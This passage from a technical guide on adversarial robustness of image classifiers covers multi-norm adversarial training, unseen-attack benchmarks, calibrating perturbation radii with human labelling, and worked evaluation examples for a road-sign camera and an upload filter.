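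The measurements agree with this reasoning. They use the networks trained on both sets in question.

| Data | Sets | Union accuracy | Accuracy under the split attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |

An attacker who can use the full budget for both changes at once, as in Engstrom and colleagues' combined test, is even stronger. A threat model with several sets therefore has to specify whether the attacker may combine them and how the budgets add up.

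### Training against a union

Adversarial training needs one or more altered versions of each image, and there are different rules for choosing them from a union of perturbation sets. Tramèr and Boneh proposed the first two rules below. Maini, Wong and Kolter added multi steepest descent (MSD) in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019).

- **Worst attack:** run a complete attack in each set, keep the result with the highest loss and train on it.
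- **Average over attacks:** run a complete attack in each set and train on all the results.
- **MSD:** run a single attack. At each step, compute the gradient once, take the steepest step for each norm from the current point, and project each result onto that norm's ball. Continue from whichever candidate has the highest loss.

Under the worst-attack rule, an L2 search doesn't use the results of the L1 search. MSD can start with an L-infinity step and continue with an L1 step in the same search, and its final point still lies in one of the balls. Each norm needs its own step size, because with equal sizes the gain predicted from the gradient is always largest for the L-infinity step. Both papers also replace the slow L1 step, which changes a single value, with one that changes many of the values with the largest gradients.

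In Maini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, MSD had a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for averaging and 34.9% for the worst-attack method. On MNIST, MSD had 58.4%, averaging 34.9% and the worst-attack method 42.1%. MSD was also less sensitive to its settings. On MNIST, about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the worst-attack runs exceeded 40%.

The CIFAR-10 advantage disappeared in a later comparison. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) trained the same kind of network with every rule, using radii of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. It added two faster rules that run only one attack per batch. One picks a norm at random from all three, and the other, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), uses only L1 and L-infinity. The times are for one pass over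 the training images.

| Training | Time per pass | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 151 s | 84.0% | 6.3% |
| Random norm | 161 s | 83.9% | 40.4% |
| Average over attacks | 479 s | 84.6% | 40.1% |
| Worst attack | 466 s | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 306 s | 81.1% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 160 s | 81.9% | 42.4% |

In this later comparison, the worst-attack rule does as well as MSD. A weak L1 attack in Maini and colleagues' earlier experiments probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Their network trained only against L1 had 7.9% accuracy under L1 attacks, while the corresponding network in the later comparison had 59.5%. The choice of rule seems to matter less than the strength of the attacks it uses. MSD still takes less compute than running three complete attacks.

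### The convex hull of two balls

E-AT leaves out L2 because of a geometric result in Croce and Hein (2019), *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. The convex hull of two balls contains both balls and every point on a straight line between their members. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if both balls lie on the correct side of it, their convex hull does too.

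The consequence for L2 takes only a few lines to derive. Let m be the correct label's lead over some other label, and let w hold the weights that determine how this lead changes with the pixels. An L1 attacker with radius ε₁ can lower the lead by ε₁ · max|wᵢ|, and an L-infinity attacker with radius ε∞ can lower it by ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ|. If both amounts are below m, then

‖w‖₂² = Σwᵢ² ≤ max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ| < m²/(ε₁ε∞).

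An L2 attacker with radius ε₂ can lower the lead by ε₂‖w‖₂, which is below m for every ε₂ up to √(ε₁ε∞). The exact radius of the largest L2 ball in the hull is slightly larger when ε₁/ε∞ is not a whole number:

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − a + a²), where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞.

For CIFAR-10 with ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the ratio ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and a is 0.5. The radius is then 12/√382.25, or 0.614. (The 2021 paper prints 0.6178, apparently a slip.) The largest L2 ball inside the union itself has radius

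√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)) = 0.218, with d = 3,072.

A change of this length can lie just outside both the L1 and L-infinity balls if it alters one value by slightly more than 8/255 and every other value by about 1/255. The usual L2 radius of 0.5 lies between the two results. Robustness in both balls therefore implies robustness at this radius for a linear classifier, but not for every classifier. These calculations ignore the limits on pixel values.

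ReLU networks are linear within small regions, so the hull result gives a proof only within the region around x. Croce and Hein trained networks to have larger regions and obtained the first provable guarantees for all norms from L1 to L-infinity at once. The method works only for small networks and fairly small radii.

For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. A network trained with E-AT, which doesn't use L2 attacks in training, had 66.4% accuracy under L2 attacks. Networks trained with the worst-attack rule and MSD, which both use L2 attacks, had 66.0% and 65.9%. Croce and Hein also varied ε₁ and ε∞ while keeping √(ε₁ε∞) near 0.62. The L2 radius guaranteed by the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but measured L2 robustness stayed about the same, as expected from the hull result.

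E-AT can also raise the union accuracy of an existing network with little extra training. Three passes over the training data raised the union accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single pass raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255.

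More recent claims are hard to compare with these figures because the radii differ. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two settings. The radii for L-infinity, L2 and L1 are 2/255, 0.5 and 12 in the first setting, and 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in the second. The largest L2 balls inside the hull have radii of 0.307 and 0.614 respectively, so both settings require more L2 robustness than the L-infinity and L1 radii imply. Neither result shows whether the method would beat 51.2% at the radii above.

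### Attacks outside the training sets

A defender who trains on a union of perturbation sets still has to list those sets in advance. Two benchmarks measure robustness when the attacker uses perturbations outside them.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark. Its original version has six attacks: L1 changes, smooth warping, changes to JPEG frequency coefficients, simulated fog, simulated snow and overlaid patterns called Gabor noise. Developers may train on L2 and L-infinity attacks but not on these six. The attacks optimise their settings, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes, to make the model fail, rather than drawing them at random.

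The scoring accounts for some attacks being harder than others. For each attack, Kang and colleagues choose six strengths, add up the model's accuracy at each, and divide by the same total for networks trained against that attack. A score of 50 means the model's total is half that of those networks. The unseen score is the mean over the six attacks. The table gives results for ImageNet-100, with L2 radii converted to pixel values between 0 and 1.

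| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
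| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training gives a much higher unseen score than no adversarial training, but among adversarially trained networks, the L-infinity score is a poor predictor of the unseen score. Raising the L-infinity training radius from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the L-infinity score by 17 points and lowered the unseen score by almost 5. The L2 score is a better predictor, and in these rows a higher L2 score always comes with a higher unseen score. Even the best network has only about half of the specialists' accuracy.

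A later paper on the benchmark, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, introduces eighteen new attacks and reports that a range of defence strategies can improve robustness to unseen attacks.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types include norm balls, deformations, colour changes and LPIPS balls. One of their scores, the competitiveness ratio, divides a model's accuracy by that of the best model trained for the attack. They report both the average ratio and the worst one. For example, if a model has 30% accuracy on one attack and 10% on another, and the best models trained for those attacks have 60% and 50%, its ratios are 50% and 20%. The average is then 35% and the worst is 20%. Another score, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes when an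 attack becomes slightly harder than those used in training.

The models did reasonably well on average, but each was less accurate than random guessing under its worst attack. That finding depends partly on the range of attack strengths, since any model fails against a strong enough attack. The ratios are more informative because they compare each model with what training can achieve at the same attack strength.

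Training on several norms helps against unseen attacks. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight attacks outside the training norms, including altered patches, altered picture frames, fog, snow and warping. The table shows four of the attacks, followed by the average and union accuracy over all eight.

| Training | Few pixels (L0) | Patches | Fog | Warping | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
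| Ordinary | 0.1% | 8.1% | 47.3% | 0.2% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 7.3% | 21.6% | 36.0% | 59.4% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| L2 | 13.2% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 56.6% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| L1 | 40.9% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual (PAT) | 23.3% | 37.9% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| Worst of three norms | 35.1% | 34.6% | 34.5% | 58.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 39.5% | 37.7% | 34.8% | 58.6% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

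E-AT's union accuracy is almost twice that of the best single-norm network. It is also higher than that of perceptual adversarial training, though that network has a different architecture. An attacker with all eight options still succeeds on about five images in six. Against fog, most of the robust networks do worse than the ordinary one.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) suggests that changing the training loss can help more than training on another attack. It tests networks against L2 changes, stAdv deformations, L-infinity changes and recolouring. Training against L2 alone gave a union accuracy of 1.2% over the four. Adding a regularisation term, a penalty in the training loss, raised this to 31.3% and lowered clean accuracy only from 91.2% to 89.4%. Training on the worst of L2 and stAdv, without the penalty, gave 11.0%. Most of the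 gain from the penalty came from stAdv, where accuracy rose from 2.1% to 48.2% although neither L2-trained network was trained on stAdv. Given the gradient masking found on MNIST, a jump of that size needs confirming with attacks that don't use gradients.

### How much transfer to assume

The networks in Croce and Hein's comparison of training rules also show how robustness carries over between norms, again with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

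| Trained against | L-infinity accuracy | L2 accuracy | L1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| L1 | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% |

Training against L1 or L-infinity attacks also gives good robustness to L2 attacks. Under L2 attacks, the L1-trained network comes within four points of the L2-trained one. Part of this robustness is guaranteed, because the L1 ball of radius 12 contains an L2 ball of radius 0.217. Under L1 and L-infinity attacks, the L2-trained network is roughly half as accurate as the networks trained against those attacks. L-infinity training gives almost no robustness to L1 attacks, and an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet had 0.0% accuracy under them.

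A defender should assume that robustness to pixel noise does not transfer to larger movements of the image, or the reverse. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests, the network trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks. The network trained on L-infinity attacks had 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could use either kind of attack on each image. Local warping is a partial exception, since every network trained on norm-bounded attacks in the eight-attack test kept more than half its accuracy under it. Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments showed that colour changes are another.

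If a defender can train on only one norm, the evidence favours L2 on ImageNet-100 and L1 on CIFAR-10 over the more common L-infinity. E-AT takes about as much compute per pass as single-norm training and covers all three norms, so there is little reason to train on one norm unless the attacker is confined to it.

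## Choosing a set and a radius

The choice of a set begins with what the robustness figure is for. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing a defence: to stop a real attacker, to learn how badly a system can fail in an unpredictable environment, and to measure progress towards human abilities. Researchers also test defences simply to rank them. Each purpose calls for different evidence about what belongs in S(x):

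- **Security:** what a particular attacker can do and would bother to do.
- **Reliability under natural change:** recordings of the changes that occur.
- **Comparison of methods:** the set that earlier papers used, realistic or not.
- **Scientific study:** the set that isolates the question, such as rotations alone for a study of how networks handle pose.

A robust accuracy figure that is useful for one purpose is rarely useful for another. For example, researchers can use robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to rank models, but a road authority can't use it to judge how well a model handles tilted signs.

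### What can change, and where

For security and reliability, the tester first needs to know what the attacker or the environment can alter. Records of past attacks are the best evidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples its image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, using methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Small norm balls contain almost none of the changes used in these two cases.

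S(x) should also describe the image at the point where the attacker changes it, and the test should run every later processing step. Suppose a website shrinks each upload by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can still reach the classifier at full size if every pixel in a block changes by 8/255 in the same direction. Averaging reduces the L2 norm of any change to at most a quarter, so an L2 radius of 2 on the upload becomes at most 0.5 at the classifier.

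Money, computing time or the number of attempts also limits the attacker. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks that only query a model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a limit of several thousand submissions offers little protection. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, compared 576 attacks on seven datasets and included the computation an attack needs in its threat models. The best attack depended on the data, the model and the threat model, so a tester can't assume that the strongest attack in one paper will be the strongest elsewhere.

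Finally, the choice of radius depends on whether a person will look at the result. If that person would reject any visible change, the radius depends on what people notice, but if they only have to recognise the content, it depends on when the label changes. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a user study of whether people notice the noise. Participants were right 35% of the time at a noise limit of 4/255, close to the one-third expected from guessing, and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also concludes from human trials that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice. An attacker who must escape notice may therefore need a smaller radius than usual, even when the content of the image is still clear.

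The table matches common situations to sets.

| Purpose and situation | Fitting set | Finding the worst case | Certificates | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: ranking defences | Customary L-infinity or L2 ball | Cheap, with gradients | Randomized smoothing, best for L2 | Anything that moves |
| Security: hidden changes to a file's pixels | Union of norm balls | One gradient attack per norm | Small networks and radii | Combined changes |
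| Security: hidden changes of unknown kind | Perceptual ball | Slow, no simple projection | Hard to obtain | Errors in the distance itself |
| Security: something stuck on an object | Patch of limited area | Gradients plus a search over positions | Specialised proofs for patches | Objects covered or removed |
| Security: any edit that keeps the content | Listed edits plus a human check | Search and human labour | None for the whole set | Edits nobody listed |
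| Reliability: a camera tilts or slips | Ranges of rotation and shift | Grid search | Mainly rotation of small images | Light and weather |
| Reliability: surfaces bend | Smooth flow fields | Gradients, which may miss whole-object shifts | Small networks | Colour changes |
| Reliability: weather or light, with paired photographs | Learned set | Random codes and gradients through the generator | Only for the generator's images | Conditions nobody photographed |
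| Reliability: the image population drifts | Distribution ball of finite order | Optimisation over the whole test set | A bound on average loss | Any single user |
| Study: brightness moving between pixels | Wasserstein ball | Slow projection | Very small radii | Shifts of whole objects |

If several rows apply and the changes can occur together, the set has to combine them.

### Calibrating a radius

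A radius must be small enough that the members of S(x) keep their label and large enough to include the changes that occur. Researchers have often judged the upper limit by eye. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), for example, puts the limit of visibility on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and the limit of recognisability at 30/255, apparently from looking at examples. A labelling test gives a figure that others can check:

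1. Draw 400 images at random from the data the classifier will meet, and replace any that people cannot label.
2. Change each image as far as the radius allows, in the direction most likely to alter its label. A program can move it towards the nearest image from another class, or a person can edit it by hand.
3. Mix the results with unaltered images and show each to five people. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) offers four answers that suit this step: the image shows y, it shows something else, it is unclear, or it shows nothing meaningful.
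4. Count an image as a failure if fewer than four of the five people answer y.
5. If the failure rate could exceed the stated limit, lower the radius and repeat.
6. Test the chosen radius once more on new images, because trying several radii gives a bad one several chances to pass by luck.

Random changes are too mild for step 2 because, in high dimensions, nearly all of them can preserve the label even when almost every ball contains a point with a different label.

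Suppose the stated limit is 5%. If k of n images fail, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate:

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

An invented example with 400 images at each radius shows how to use it.

| Radius | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 44 | 11.0% | 8.3% to 14.4% | Lower it |
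| 12/255 | 18 | 4.5% | 2.9% to 7.0% | Lower it |
| 8/255 | 10 | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.5% | Confirm on new images |

The radius of 12/255 does not pass even though its measured failure rate is below 5%, because the true rate could be as high as 7%. A small sample would also reject good radii. With 100 images, the upper end of the interval is below 5% only if no image fails, so a radius with a true failure rate of 2% would pass 13% of the time. With 400 images, up to 11 failures are acceptable, and the same radius would pass 89% of the time. The sample size is the number of images, not the number of answers, because five people's answers about one image provide little information about other images.

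If the limit is whether people notice a change, rather than whether they would change the label, the study needs a different question and analysis. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a protocol for this. Participants must pass a colour-vision test and a comprehension check before they rate how modified each image looks. An attack counts as imperceptible only if the average ratings of altered and real images differ by no more than a stated tolerance, which the study set at 0.2. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which a small study could do by chance. With 346 participants, three colour-changing attacks and three based on diffusion models all failed the test. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks, so a model can screen images but not replace the participants.

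Recorded changes set the lower limit on the radius. The tester measures the distance between each original and its recorded changed version, then reports the share of these distances that fall within the radius. If a radius large enough to cover the recorded changes also allows changes that alter an example's true label, the tester needs a set with a different shape.

A perturbation set whose radius matches the visual size of an ordinary change can still exclude that change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, to compare adversarial changes of 8/255 with harmless ones. The average distance was 0.067 for the attack, 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The attack and the crop are about equally large by this measure, but an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 excludes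 the crop of any image with sharp edges.

### Robustness curves and the scale of a dataset

Testing at a calibrated radius still measures robustness only at that radius. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the radius ε. The function R(ε) is the share of test images for which some member of the ball of radius ε causes an error, so robust accuracy at ε is 1 − R(ε).

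Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of 22 recent conference papers on robustness gave results for only one radius. When they compared small CIFAR-10 networks at several radii, adversarial training was the best of four robust training methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 8%, while that of a method that trains on provable bounds fell from 57% to 27%. They also prove that for any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every radius on the first list and the other at every radius on the second.

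A minimum-norm attack can produce the whole curve of accuracy against radius without a separate attack at each radius. It searches for the nearest error to each image, and sorting the distances gives the curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends such curves as the main tool for evaluation. Like any attack result, the measured curve is optimistic, because the attack may miss closer errors.

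Risse and colleagues also measured how close images from different classes are to each other. If two such images are D apart, the point halfway between them is in both of the balls of radius D/2 around them. No classifier can give that point both labels, so none can be robust on both images at that radius. The table lists the smallest distances they found, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the radius at which the balls meet.

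| Dataset | Smallest L-infinity distance | Balls meet at | Smallest L2 distance | Balls meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112/255 | 3.03 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 46/255 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34/255 | 3.61 | 1.8 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9/255 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

CIFAR-10 images and the traffic sign images have the same number of pixels, but the usual L2 radius of 0.5 is too large for at least one pair of traffic signs, and the L-infinity radius of 8/255 is barely small enough. These distances show where perfect robustness becomes impossible, but one close pair has little effect on average accuracy, so they don't show how far a typical image can be changed before its label is wrong.

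A radius smaller than the distance between classes in a dataset isn't necessarily safe. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, except for a few noisy examples, classes in four image datasets are separated by 3 to 7 times the typical attack radius, so a classifier that is robust on those images can exist. But the ball around an image can still contain an image of another class that isn't in the dataset, as the hand-edited MNIST digits showed. The distance between classes also doesn't predict how hard robustness is to achieve. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes but different robust accuracies.

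The right radius can vary within a dataset. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) adjusts the radius for each training image. The average settled near 11/255, with some images well above 8/255 and others below it. These radii depend on what the network could learn, so they can't replace human labels, but they suggest that a single radius is too strict for some images and too lenient for others.

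### A road-sign camera

Suppose engineers want to know how reliably a car's camera reads road signs, including signs that someone has tampered with. Let x be a straight-on daylight picture of a sign, 64 × 64 pixels in size. Someone may add a sticker, light then falls on the sign, and the camera records it from some position. The set follows the same order:

S(x) = {P_v(L_a(x with pattern p at place m))}, where

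- m is a rectangle covering at most 5% of the sign, or nothing at all, and p is any printable pattern inside it;
- L_a multiplies every pixel value by a number a between 0.5 and 1.3 and trims the result to 1;
- P_v rotates the picture by up to 10°, shifts it by up to 3 pixels each way and rescales it by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, with recorded background filling the gaps.

The limits on light and pose should come from recordings. If 990 of 1,000 recorded signs fall inside them, the true coverage is probably between 98.2% and 99.5%. That interval assumes each sign was recorded on a separate drive. A thousand frames from one drive would be much weaker evidence, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

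People also have to label the images of signs with stickers on them, because a sticker can change the correct label. For example, a strip of black tape can turn the 3 on a speed-limit sign into an 8, and a classifier that then reads 8 is correct. The engineers should leave such images out of the robustness score and address the danger another way, such as by checking the reading against a map.

A grid search is appropriate for changes in pose and lighting. Eleven angles, 5 × 5 shifts, 3 scales and 5 brightness levels give 4,125 combinations per sign, or about 2.1 million predictions for 500 signs. A finer search can then test values near the worst combinations.

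Stickers need a different attack because the attacker has to print the pattern before knowing the angle or the light. The attack therefore chooses m and p to maximise the average loss over many poses and brightness levels. Vassilev and colleagues describe this technique, expectation over transformation, as a way to make adversarial examples survive changes of angle and viewpoint. For each of several places m:

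1. Draw 50 random combinations of pose and light.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to p and change p to raise the loss.
3. Repeat with new combinations until the loss stops rising.
4. Test the finished sticker on 1,000 combinations that the search has not used.

The engineers should then print the strongest stickers and photograph them, since a simulation can get the printer's colours or the camera's blur wrong. Maximising over the sticker, pose and light together would give a lower accuracy, but it would assume that the attacker controls the pose and light as well as the sticker.

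Suppose the classifier reads 460 of 500 signs correctly at every point of the grid. On a further 100 signs, the search finds 15 for which some sticker causes a misreading in at least half of the new views. The engineers may then claim that the classifier read 92% of daylight signs correctly under every tested combination of pose and light, with a 95% interval of 89% to 94%. They may also claim that the best stickers found, covering up to 5% of the sign, fooled it on 15% of signs in at least half of the new views. A better search could make both results worse. Neither result covers night, snow, larger stickers or removed signs.

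### An upload filter and a motivated evader

A filter that blocks prohibited pictures faces an attacker who edits the file directly. The evader doesn't care whether the edit is visible, as long as viewers can still recognise the content. Let E be a list of ten kinds of edit, each at five strengths: cropping, rotation, blur, recolouring, brightness changes, masking, added frames, overlaid text, stretching and JPEG compression. E also includes leaving the picture alone. Then

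S(x) = {x′ = e₂(e₁(x)) + δ : e₁ and e₂ are in E, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255, x′ is a valid image, and at least four of five reviewers still recognise the prohibited content}.

No program can compute the last condition, so the attack searches without it and people check the results:

1. Try all 50 single edits and all 2,250 ordered pairs of different kinds of edit on each picture.
2. If the filter still blocks every version, take the ten with the lowest scores and use PGD to add δ.
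3. Give human testers the same upload page that real users have and let them try their own combinations from E.
4. Show reviewers only the versions that pass the filter. If they can't recognise the content, go on to the next passing version before counting the picture as safe.

Reviewing only successful versions saves most of the labour. The PGD step assumes that the attacker knows the model. This is a sensible precaution because adversarial examples made on a substitute model often also work on the target.

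Suppose the filter blocks 300 prohibited pictures in their original form. The search finds versions of 120 of them that pass the filter, and 105 of those 120 have at least one passing version that is still recognisable. The operator can claim that testers using two listed edits and noise of up to 16/255 evaded the filter with 35% of the pictures (95% interval 30% to 41%). The report should also give the share of harmless uploads that the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would also block every evasion.

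The share of evaders who fail can be lower than 65%, because an evader with several suitable pictures needs only one to get through. With five such pictures and independent chances, that happens 1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88% of the time. The evader can also use an edit outside E or take a new picture. When moderators find a new kind of edit in real uploads, they should add it to E and repeat the test.

### Signs of a bad choice

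The main danger with any new set is a weak search, as with the Wasserstein defence that a better attack broke. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps finds no more errors, and comparing the attack with random search and with attacks that don't use gradients. If either finds errors that the gradient attack misses, the gradient attack needs improvement.

Accuracy should fall as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an exception in classifiers for paper ballots. Under one version of PGD, a network's accuracy was 0% at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, where the attacker can submit any image and the true robust accuracy is therefore zero. The attack failed because its gradients had become unreliable, and a version with a different loss function behaved as expected.

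No classifier can have robust accuracy above guessing at an L-infinity radius of 0.5, because every image can be changed to the same grey image within that radius. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so Carlini and colleagues reject any claim of typical robustness beyond that distance.

A result at a single radius hides such faults and can also hide overfitting. Risse and colleagues found that some curves bend near the radius used in training, which may mean that training moved the nearest errors just outside the ball. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) points out that the threat level is often unknown or changing in deployment, so the radius a system faces may differ from the one tested.

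A robustness claim can also cover more than the perturbation set it is based on. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that ImageNet models built to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255 can do so and still draw category boundaries very different from people's. The paper leaves open whether this holds for other definitions of robustness. Developers who call a model "robust" after one test at 4/255 should likewise limit the claim to the set and radius they tested.

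### What to report

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a model for a testable claim, which states the accuracy, the norm, the radius and the attacker's access in one sentence. For most sets, a reader needs more detail to repeat the test:

- **The set:** its formula, its limits and the evidence for them, including padding rules and human labelling results. The units matter too. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of financial charts at radii of up to 1/255, defines the limit on raw pixel values and converts it for networks that rescale their inputs.
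- **The attacker:** goal, knowledge, number of attempts and whether changes can combine.
- **The search:** every attack, with its step size, number of steps and restarts. An attack adapted to the defence is essential.
- **The results:** clean accuracy, a curve that continues until accuracy reaches zero, and a robust accuracy that counts an image only if every attack fails on it.
- **The materials:** code and the exact trained model.

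Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. They also point out that certificates cover only the images they were computed for. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set proves nothing about the next image a camera records. It supports an estimate for new images only if they come from the same source as the test set.

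Vassilev and colleagues find that results in this field often can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods. They recommend reporting accuracy and robustness together, since a new method often improves one and worsens the other. A developer who needs a custom set can make comparison easier by also reporting results on the usual norm ball, labelled as a benchmark and kept separate from the claim about real use.
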